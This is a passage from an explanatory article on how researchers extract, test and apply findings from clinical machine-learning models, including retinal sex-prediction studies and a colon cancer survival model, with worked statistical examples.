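# How findings are extracted from trained clinical models, tested, and put to use by clinicians

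## What it means to extract a finding from a clinical model

A clinical model is a machine-learning model trained on patient data to predict a diagnosis, an outcome or another patient trait. Some of these models predict well by using patterns that medicine has not described. Extracting a finding means identifying such a pattern and describing it so that people can look for it without the model. For example, Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports that researchers traced a neural network's predictions to a subtle slur, not previously described in the medical literature, in the heart tracings of some people at high risk of sudden cardiac death.

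### Why an accurate prediction is not yet medical knowledge

Clinical models usually learn from labelled examples. For example, researchers might gather 100,000 chest X-rays and label each one according to whether the patient had a particular disease. The untrained model guesses the label for every image. The training algorithm measures how far each guess is from the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the guesses fit the labels well. But a model that is too flexible can also learn chance patterns in the training set that don't hold for other patients, which statisticians call overfitting. To detect it, researchers hold back some patients' data during training and measure the model's accuracy on those patients, as Couckuyt, Seurinck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges in translational machine learning*.

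Older statistical methods use measurements that somebody chose in advance. Deep networks build their own measurements from raw pixels or waveforms, so they can pick up patterns that people didn't think to measure. Nobody can read such a pattern directly from the network, because it is spread over millions of numbers, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a doctor would recognise.

Training also rewards any pattern that fits the labels. If a hospital scans its sicker patients on a different machine, the model can fit the labels by detecting traces of the machine instead of the disease. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Even a sound pattern has limited scientific use until someone extracts it from the model. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, argue that predictive patterns from a single dataset rarely help until someone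 generalises them to new settings, and that people can only generalise what they understand. A doctor who receives only a risk score learns that the patient may be in danger, but not what is physically different about the patient or in which cases the score will be wrong.

### The five steps

A pattern on its way from a trained model to a clinic passes through five steps:

1. A clinical model predicts a diagnosis or outcome well in patients outside its training data.
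2. Researchers extract a pattern that the model uses.
3. They define the pattern so that other people can measure it without the model. It is now a candidate finding.
4. They test the candidate finding in new patients.
5. Clinicians put it to use.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A model can perform well in tests at many hospitals even if researchers are wrong about which pattern it uses, because those tests check only the model's scores. The candidate finding needs a separate test, in which people measure it directly and compare it with patients' outcomes.

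Ludwig and Mullainathan's study concerns judges, not patients, but it shows in unusual detail how a pattern is extracted and defined. They trained a network to predict, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions. Adjusting for age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied barely reduced the photograph's predictive power, so most of the signal remained unexplained.

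To find out, the researchers generated pairs of synthetic faces that were as alike as possible except in the network's predicted chance of detention. Paid participants guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance. Their accuracy began modestly above 50% and, with feedback, reached nearly 70%. They then described the difference in words, and a sizable share named how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group rated mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions. Detention rates for the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants differed by 5.5 percentage points, though the study left open whether grooming causes the judges' decisions. A second round, with grooming held constant, produced another feature, a heavier face.

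Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately used strangers because someone who stares at altered images for long enough may project ideas onto them, as people do with ink blots. They call this the Rorschach test problem. The same problem arises in medicine whenever the cardiologist or pathologist who names a pattern also belongs to the team that built the model.

A pattern can be defined by measurement rather than by eye. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Discovery and Clinical Validation*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) take the regions of tumour scans that a network relied on and compute their radiomic features, which are standard numerical measurements of properties such as shape and texture. Another team can repeat the calculation, though a texture statistic may mean little to a radiologist.

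### Ways of getting the pattern out

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output. One common method is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would shift the output. The map does not show which feature of a marked area mattered, so a bright patch over the heart could reflect the heart's size, its outline or something in the tissue.

A counterfactual is an altered version of a real input, made to show what would change the model's prediction. Usually a second, generative model alters the input, and people compare the versions, as the participants did with the mug shots. The comparison can mislead if the generative model changes several things at once or draws something no real patient has.

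A model represents each image, record or sample internally as a list of numbers called an embedding. A clustering algorithm groups embeddings that are close to each other, and experts examine each group and try to name what its members have in common.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of thousands, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one nameable thing. *Glyph* (2026) applies SAEs to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It interprets the resulting features as coded clinical concepts.

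Distillation here means replacing a complex model with a simple one built on the signals the complex model used. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) describes a version for tables of patient measurements. The method identifies the dimensions of a network's embeddings that track disease and translates them into rules about ordinary clinical values. On diabetes and heart-disease data, the rules recovered predictors that doctors already recognised, which is a fair check on the method but not a new medical finding.

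Extraction is unnecessary when a model is readable by design, because anyone can inspect the weights of a regression or the branches of a small decision tree. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for physicists, advise trying such models first because they often perform as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data. Scans are harder because someone must first choose the measurements for a regression, and those measurements will not include a pattern that nobody has described.

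### Four claims a finding may make

A candidate finding that survives testing may become a biomarker. *The BEST Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses the word for any defined characteristic measured as an indicator of normal biology, disease, or response to an exposure or treatment. This definition is broad, and the same biomarker can support quite different claims.

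The weakest claim is that the pattern and the disease are associated, meaning they occur together more often than expected by chance. In *A conceptual framework for prognostic research*, Kent, Cancelliere and colleagues (2020) treat association studies as a way to screen candidates for stricter tests.

A prognostic marker indicates how people who already have a disease are likely to fare. To support a claim of prognosis, researchers should measure the marker first and then follow the patients, ideally from a common starting point such as the onset of the illness.

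A claim of treatment benefit is harder to establish. The biomarker in such a claim is called predictive, which here means only that it identifies which patients benefit from a given treatment. Suppose 70% of marker-positive patients on a new drug survive five years, against 50% of marker-negative patients. If the figures on the standard drug are also 70% and 50%, the new drug improves survival in neither group and the marker is merely prognostic, even though the drug seems to suit marker-positive patients. A marker can also look useless because both groups do equally well on the new drug, when the marker-positive patients would have done far worse without it. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016) describes both situations and concludes that researchers generally cannot tell the two kinds of marker apart by studying only patients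 who received the treatment.

According to *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, researchers who want to show that a marker predicts benefit from a treatment need a randomised trial with a comparison group, measurements of the marker in both groups, and a formal test of whether the treatment effect differs between patients with and without the marker. They can use stored samples from an old trial if they fix the analysis in advance and then replicate the result.

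The last kind of finding is causal, meaning that changing the predictor would change the outcome. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mortality model in which taking medication is associated with a higher risk of death. This association does not show that patients would live longer if they stopped taking it. Yet Ramspek and colleagues found that 46 of the 180 observational studies they examined from leading journals (26%) confused prediction with causation. Fourteen of the 47 prediction studies interpreted their predictors as causes. One of these, which presented a dementia risk score, concluded that a high body mass index was protective.

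A marker can be useful without being a cause. For example, dying heart muscle releases a protein into the blood, and doctors can use that protein to detect a heart attack even though it didn't cause the attack. But a drug developer looking for a target does need a cause, and preferably a mechanism. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sensibly argues that a proposed mechanism should account for observations beyond those that suggested it, and should identify the conditions under which the pattern it explains no longer holds.

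### Reading the numbers

A hypothetical new marker is present in 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and absent in 90% of people who do not (its specificity). If 1% of the population has the disease, 100 of every 10,000 people are ill, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 10%, or 990, also test positive. Of the 1,070 positive results, 80 are correct, or about 7.5%. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of positive results would be correct.

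Doctors often misjudge this. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. On a score that weighted answers by confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students, and 69% of them got the breast cancer problem wrong.

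Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off chosen. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because it always compares one affected person with one unaffected person, the AUC doesn't depend on how rare the disease is. The marker in the example has an AUC of 0.85 if ties count as half, which seems good, but more than nine in ten of its positive results are wrong.

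An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, take an example from a Canadian study of hepatitis A. Among people who had eaten shrimp or prawns, 8 had the infection and 7 did not; among the others, 2 had it and 29 did not. Dividing 8/7 by 2/29 gives an odds ratio of about 16.6. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' risks only when the outcome is rare, so this result does not mean that people who ate shrimp or prawns had sixteen times the risk. If half of one group and a quarter of another fall ill, the first group has twice the risk, but the odds ratio is 3.

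A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen over time among people who have not yet had one. D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues (2024), in *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, illustrate this with six smokers and six non-smokers. One person in each group dies within a year, so the share who die is the same. But the smoker dies after six months and the non-smoker after twelve, so the smokers contribute 5 person-years of observation and the non-smokers 5.5, and the ratio of the death rates is 1.1. D'Arrigo and colleagues also warn against taking a hazard ratio as a measure of prognostic accuracy. A marker can be associated with double the death rate and still distinguish poorly between individual patients.

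All these figures come from samples, so researchers usually report them with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In a study of Australian naval recruits that George and colleagues cite, 20.3% of those with shoe inserts had an adverse effect such as a blister, compared with 12.4% of those without. The risk ratio was 1.63, but its interval ran from 0.96 to 2.76, which includes 1, so the inserts may have made no difference.

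A narrow interval indicates little sampling error, but the association may still be misleading because of a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed marker and the outcome. Smokers tend to drink more than other people, so a researcher who compares drinkers with abstainers and ignores smoking will find more lung cancer among the drinkers whether or not alcohol contributes to it. Statistical adjustment can help, but researchers have to know which factors to adjust for, and as Ramspek and colleagues point out, they cannot learn that from the data alone.

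External validation tests a model or finding on patients from hospitals or cohorts that were not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, insist that researchers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting it to the new data. The new patients should also resemble the people on whom doctors would use the model. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, recruited people aged 40 to 69, so success there doesn't show how well a model would work in anyone older.

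Performance usually drops when a model is tested on outside cohorts. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in such tests, and that over two-thirds of the studies had not done one. Larger drops occur, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested the model at a large academic centre, its AUC was 0.63 and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

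### When several models agree

External validation takes time and needs data that a team may not have. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) propose consistency as an earlier sign that an extracted pattern belongs to the disease. They argue that if a model gives the same explanation for the same class of patients with a disease, that explanation is more likely to reflect how the disease arises. The case is stronger when several independent models lead to the same explanation, or when the explanation correlates with known accompanying illnesses or demographic variables.

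Baxter and Germani doubt that foundation models suit this purpose. Such models are so large and deep that people struggle to understand how they work, and the usual tools, including saliency maps, may be too unwieldy to apply to them. They also point to research on language models and Newtonian physics, a field far simpler than human disease, which suggests that broader training does not yield broader knowledge. Their article is a theoretical exercise about the values behind technical choices, and it tests none of this on patients. *Glyph* starts from the opposite premise, that broad pretraining leaves unexplored clinical features in the embeddings and that SAEs can isolate them. If SAEs work as intended, they weaken the objection about readability, but they do not establish whether the features are true of the disease.

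A weakness of the argument from consistency is that models trained on similar data can share an error. Ten networks with different designs will all consistently rely on which scanner took an image if that separates the sick from the healthy in their shared training images. Correlation with demographic variables is also ambiguous, because a pattern that follows age may be a sign of disease or just of age. Baxter and Germani themselves give some reason for worry when they discuss fairness. In their experience, single centres pretrain most medical foundation models on single datasets, and researchers who use these models generally find consistent biases between patient subgroups in the embeddings.

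Agreement between models is stronger evidence for a finding when their training data are more independent. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on data collected in different countries with different equipment, provide better evidence when they agree than two networks with different architectures trained on the same archive.

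## Retinal photographs that reveal a patient's sex

A retinal photograph, also called a fundus photograph, shows the inner surface of the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from it. The macula, which handles sharp central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre. Ophthalmologists had studied these photographs for generations without suspecting that they could reveal a patient's sex.

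*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, posted in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018) showed that neural networks could predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs. The Google researchers trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several traits. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 both in 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and in 999 from EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The training images came from the same two sources, so this was not yet a test on outside data.

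In 2021 a group of clinicians repeated the result without writing any code, using an automated Google service to train a network on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the drop came from patients with disease of the fovea, for whom the network was right 69.4% of the time, against 85.4% for the others. The clinicians inferred that the fovea contains part of the signal. That is plausible, but patients with a damaged fovea may also have other changes in the retina, and the network had trained on a mostly healthy population. The clinicians also tested the network on 714 UK Biobank photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade. Accuracy was still 77%, so at least some of the signal remains in poor photographs.

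### What a saliency map can show

Poplin and colleagues used heat maps to look for the source of the signal. For each trait, they trained a separate, smaller network that assigned a weight to each region of the image. Three ophthalmologists then examined 100 maps per trait without knowing which trait each map was for. For sex, they agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. These maps describe the smaller networks, which were less accurate than the ones used for the published scores. Like other saliency maps, they also show only the location of the signal.

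A more common kind of saliency map has the same limit, and its calculation shows why. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the fact that an image network passes a picture through many layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a small grid whose cells record how strongly some pattern is present in each part of the picture. In one standard network, VGG-16, the last grids have 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one answer, such as "male", and calculates how much the score would change if each cell changed slightly. Averaging over all the cells of feature map $k$ gives that map a weight:

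$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all up and replaces negative values with zero:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is one 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph. Suppose one feature map responds to thick vessels, and thick vessels raise the male score. Its weight is then positive, and the final map is bright wherever there are thick vessels. But the map shows only the location, so the viewer has to guess that thickness mattered.

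Guided Grad-CAM makes the picture sharper by multiplying the coarse grid, pixel by pixel, by a second map that traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative contributions along the way. But the sharpness may come from the photograph and not from the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. Plain Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. The maps that failed this test resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. In a retinal photograph, the disc and the vessels have the most conspicuous edges, so Guided Grad-CAM could highlight them whatever the network uses.

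*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that confounding factors can distort the test, and describes tasks on which the pixel-tracing step of Guided Grad-CAM does as well as a plain gradient. For medical findings, it is safest to treat any saliency map as a source of ideas and check those ideas some other way.

### Fourteen hypotheses, five differences

In 2023, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in Vancouver did this in four phases, using separate photographs to train the network, explore hypotheses and verify them (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*).

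In the first phase they trained a VGG-16 network to tell men's eyes from women's. They used only healthy eyes, because the network could have inferred sex from a disease that is more common in one sex. They had 4,746 photographs for training and testing, compared with Google's well over a million. The AUC was only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on the other. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

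In the second phase, Guided Grad-CAM maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The researchers also used feature visualisation, which gradually alters a photograph to raise the network's score for one sex. Raising the score for "male" added thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels and sharpened the edge of the disc. From these impressions, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses, each specifying a measurable quantity and the direction in which it differs between the sexes. One was that the area around the optic disc is darker in men.

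In the third phase, they measured all 14 quantities in 100 new photographs. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about one in two. So in the fourth phase they retested the nine that had met this threshold on 400 further photographs, and corrected the results for the number of tests. Five remained significant. The table gives each effect size, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

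| Measurement | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the vessel network (more in men) | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Vessel branches (more in men) | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc (darker in men) | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Total vessel length (greater in men) | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper temporal quarter (greater in men) | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
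| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower temporal quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |

(By the paper's own figures, a tenth measurement, vessel coverage of the macula, also passed the first round, but it is missing from the second.)

Every effect shrank in the second set of photographs. This is normal after a small first round, because only differences that happen to look large are selected, and it shows why the second set was necessary. The remaining effects are small. With an effect size of 0.30, a random man has more nodes than a random woman about 58% of the time; with 0.19, about 55%. Nodes, branches and total length are also nearly a single finding, because a vessel tree with more branches has more nodes and a greater total length.

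The evidence for two of the five, total length and upper temporal coverage, is weaker than calling them "verified" implies. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had stated the directions beforehand, but these two results would not have reached significance in two-sided tests with the same correction.

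Eye size could also explain part of the difference between men's and women's retinal vessels. Men's eyes are longer on average, and a camera with a fixed angle of view captures more of the retina in a longer eye. Delavari and colleagues corrected the disc area and the vessel-free zone for scale, but they reported nodes and branches as raw counts and vessel length in pixels. Neural networks may have the same problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, found signs that pretrained retinal models respond to the scale of the image and the position of the retina within it.

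### Teaching people to see the differences

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the features. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one man's and one woman's retina side by side and chose which they thought was the man's. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. After training, they did another 100 trials without feedback.

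Before training, the ophthalmologists picked correctly 51.6% of the time and the non-experts 52.0%, neither distinguishable from guessing. Afterwards they scored 65.9% and 66.2%, so both groups still got about a third of the pairs wrong. The effect size for the ophthalmologists' gain was 2.63, which is extremely large for behavioural research. It is so large because the spread in their scores was small compared with the gain of 14 percentage points.

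These scores can be compared directly with the network's AUC because participants made the same kind of choice that an AUC is based on. A score of 66% is equivalent to an AUC of 0.66, which is at the lower end of the Vancouver network's results and far below Google's 0.97. Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network.

The experiment cannot show that the descriptions were responsible, because every participant received both the presentation and the practice. Practising on fifty pairs with feedback might have taught people something even without the descriptions, as feedback did in Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of mug shots. A third group that practised without hearing about vessels or discs would have shown whether the descriptions helped.

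Clinical experience made no difference to how much participants improved. Non-experts did better than experts during practice, at 80.2% against 74.3%, though accuracy fell in both groups once the feedback stopped. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a classic experiment on sexing day-old chicks, a skill that takes professionals years to learn. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices quickly matched the professionals. The hard part may be finding the feature. If so, a well-defined finding could spread quickly among doctors, and pathologists have learned to recognise a model-derived feature in colon cancer. These results don't show whether doctors diagnose better when a model explains its predictions.

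### Changing the picture instead of marking it

Counterfactuals address the main weakness of saliency maps. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) describes StylEx, a Google method that produces counterfactuals one feature at a time.

The first step is to train a classifier for the task and check its accuracy on held-out images, because there is little point in explaining a classifier that performs poorly.

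The researchers then use the classifier to help train an image generator. The generator compresses each real image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises the generator if the rebuilt image looks different from the original, or if the classifier gives the two images different scores. The second penalty forces the generator to keep whatever the classifier uses, even a faint sign of disease that an ordinary generator might lose because it hardly affects the image's overall appearance.

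In the third step, software searches the generator's internal controls, several of which tend to correspond to separate visual properties. It turns each control up and down by a fixed amount, regenerates the image and records how much the classifier's prediction changes. After repeating this on many images, it keeps the controls that often change the prediction by more than 0.15, and drops any that raise it in some images and lower it in others. The remaining controls are called attributes.

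Finally, a panel looks at pairs of images that differ in the strength of a single attribute. The panel includes machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinician who specializes in that type of image. The clinician proposes what has changed, and the group discusses why the change might help the classifier.

Lang and colleagues applied the method to eight predictions from three kinds of image:

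| Image | Prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 0.79 |
| Front of the eye | Poorly controlled blood sugar (HbA1c of 9% or more) | 0.70 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.94 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.71 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 |
| Chest X-ray | Patient recorded as Black | 0.96 |

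The researchers considered a classifier worth explaining only if it scored about 0.8 or higher, and the smoking and blood-sugar classifiers scored well below that.

Some attributes were already familiar to doctors. For cataract, the method drew spokes reaching from the edge of the lens towards its centre, a textbook sign. Finding known signs is a useful check, because a method that missed them would deserve little trust on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

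One attribute linked to the classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin was thicker, denser eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and in this dataset the eyeliner attribute also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder. Even if the classifier works well in a clinic where many women wear eyeliner, it might fail where few do.

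The blood-sugar task produced an attribute that may be new. The predicted chance of high blood sugar rose as the rim of the eyelid became paler. The panel suggested early changes in the lid's oil-producing glands as a possible cause, since disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes. It also listed make-up, hygiene products, medication and irritants as possible causes.

Both attributes are on the eyelids, so a saliency map would have marked much the same area for each, and a viewer could not have told the medical sign from the makeup. With the counterfactual, the viewer sees eyeliner appear in one pair of images and the lid turn pale in the other.

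For sex, StylEx identified a feature that the Vancouver team had not considered. Making the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible raised the predicted chance that the patient was male. According to Lang and colleagues, earlier research would suggest the opposite. The panel wondered whether the men and women in UK Biobank differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. The two attempts to explain how a network predicts sex from retinal photographs therefore found different patterns. Both may be right, because a network can combine many weak signals, but neither explains an AUC above 0.9.

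The StylEx study also stops at an earlier stage than the Vancouver study did. To confirm the eyelid finding, someone would have to grade real eyelids and compare the grades with blood tests. Lang and colleagues present their attributes as hypotheses and say that the method cannot establish causes. In some cases their experts could see that an image had changed but could not describe or explain the change.

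The team went back to the data in one case, where a classifier for race had responded to the position of the collarbones. This position looks different on an X-ray when the patient is in a hospital bed instead of standing. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report in a Google article that the mix of bed and standing X-rays differed by recorded race, in the direction that would explain the classifier's response to collarbone position.

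Later methods produce counterfactual images in other ways, and the realism of these images remains a concern. In *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* (2023), five ophthalmologists tried to tell real cross-sectional retinal scans from counterfactual ones. Their average accuracy was 76.6%, but two scored 98% and 94%, partly by looking at the background behind and in front of the retina. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, to add signs of diabetic eye disease to a photograph or remove them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier, without a separate generator. Its developers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

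### From sex to disease

Sex is a convenient trait for testing these methods. It is recorded with nearly every medical image, the two groups are of similar size, and the label is almost always right. (One validation photograph in the code-free study came from a person whose recorded and genetic sex differed, and the network's prediction matched the genetic sex.) Ophthalmologists also started with no knowledge of the signs, so any ability they gained had to come from the experiment. But clinicians don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, and Delavari and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical value of their approach is unproven.

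Disease is harder in several ways. Diagnoses can be wrong or late, and people with a disease often differ from others in age, treatment and where they were photographed. In Lang and colleagues' blood-sugar classifier, for example, a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring that usually comes with age, lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suspected that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. A doctor who screens for a rare disease also sees mostly people without it, whereas the participants in Vancouver always chose between one man and one woman.

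The Vancouver group has since studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels caused by diabetes. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell sex from 2,967 photographs of eyes with the condition. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. The better of two networks had an AUC of 0.75. Guided Grad-CAM maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The researchers took this as a hint that women with the condition may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the abnormal growth of new vessels.

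This result is weaker than the one from 2023 because it stops at the second phase. The researchers caution that the maps cannot identify which lesions the networks used. The maps may also differ for a simpler reason. Each map shows the evidence for the predicted sex, so the women's maps show support for "female" and the men's show support for "male", and these can lie in different places even if the disease does not differ. Delavari and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that Ilanchezian and colleagues had found a similar split in 2021, in a study of sex classification rather than diabetic retinopathy. The optic disc supplied most of the evidence for men, and the macula most of the evidence for women. Counting cases of macular swelling and new vessel growth in comparable men and women would be a direct test and would not require a network. Ipek Oruc, who leads the Vancouver laboratory,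 says in the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* that a follow-up study is under way.

Researchers in Japan have instead predicted sex from measurements that people chose. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used a regression on 42 properties of the retina, including vessel angles, the shape of the disc and the colour around it. The regression identified sex with 80.4% accuracy in adults aged 40 or over on the island of Kumejima. In their studies, women had more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener area around the disc. The greener area may be the same difference that Delavari and colleagues found, because converting a colour photograph to grey normally gives green the most weight, so a greener area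 would look brighter. Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the deep networks' predictions as elusive.

The researchers also turned the regression's output into an index from 0 (a typically male retina) to 1 (a typically female one) and tested whether it was related to diabetes or high blood pressure in 1,653 people with healthy eyes. Women with diabetes averaged 0.74 and other women 0.64, and the difference for high blood pressure was smaller. Men showed neither pattern. Only 27 of the women had diabetes, and the diagnosis came from interviews, not blood tests. When the researchers put sex, age, smoking and both diseases into one regression that let each disease's effect differ between men and women, only sex was significantly associated with the index.

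## Tumour cells next to fat in colon cancer

It is hard to predict how a patient with bowel cancer will fare after surgery, and the prediction affects treatment. In stage II, the tumour has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes, and chemotherapy after surgery helps only a small subset of patients. In stage III, the cancer has reached the nodes and chemotherapy is standard, though its type and duration vary. Pathologists examine stained slices of the removed tumour for signs of higher risk, but patients at the same stage still have very different outcomes.

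In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a clinical model on such slides and extracted from it a pattern of tumour cells clumped close to fat. Pathologists in Italy later tested the pattern in new patients, the fourth of the five steps, by looking for it with ordinary microscopes.

### From a survival model to 200 clusters

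Researchers from Google and the Medical University of Graz in Austria trained the model on slides from 3,652 patients. One network outlined the tumour, and a second gave the patient a risk score based on patches of tissue about half a millimetre across. The second network learned what to look for only from how long each patient had lived and whether the patient had died of the cancer. For each death from the cancer, training raised that patient's score relative to the scores of patients who were still under observation at the time.

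The AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.70 in 1,239 held-out patients from the same period and 0.69 in 738 more recent ones. Every patient came from the Graz archive, so neither result is an external validation. Adding the score to standard clinical and pathological data raised the AUC by 0.055 in the first group and 0.038 in the second.

The team first checked whether the network had simply rediscovered what pathologists already record. Tumour depth, lymph node status, grade and the other standard data accounted for only 18% of the variation in its scores. To explain more of it, the team sorted the patches by appearance. A separate network, trained on everyday photographs to judge which images look alike, turned each of 100,000 patches into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then grouped the embeddings into clusters. It starts with $k$ provisional centres,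 assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings $x_i$ and the centres $\mu_{c(i)}$ of their clusters:

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

The researchers tried values of $k$ from 10 to 500 and chose 200. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of patches that belonged to each cluster. They used a linear regression to estimate the patient's risk score from these percentages.

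### What the explained variance means

The share of variance that a regression explains is called $R^2$. If $s_i$ is the network's score for patient $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ the regression's estimate of it and $\bar{s}$ the average score, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

With all 200 clusters, $R^2$ adjusted for the number of clusters was 0.73 in the first validation set and 0.80 in the second. With ten selected clusters, it was 0.57 and 0.61. The mix of tissue types in patients' tumours, as judged by general appearance, therefore accounts for most of the variation in their scores. $R^2$ also measures how much variation is unexplained, which a saliency map cannot do.

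But this $R^2$ measures how well the clusters explain the network's scores, not the patients' survival. With an AUC of 0.70, the network ranks about three in ten pairs of patients wrongly, and the clusters may explain its mistakes as well as its successes. A high $R^2$ also does not prove that the network uses these patterns, because the clusters could correlate with something else it detects.

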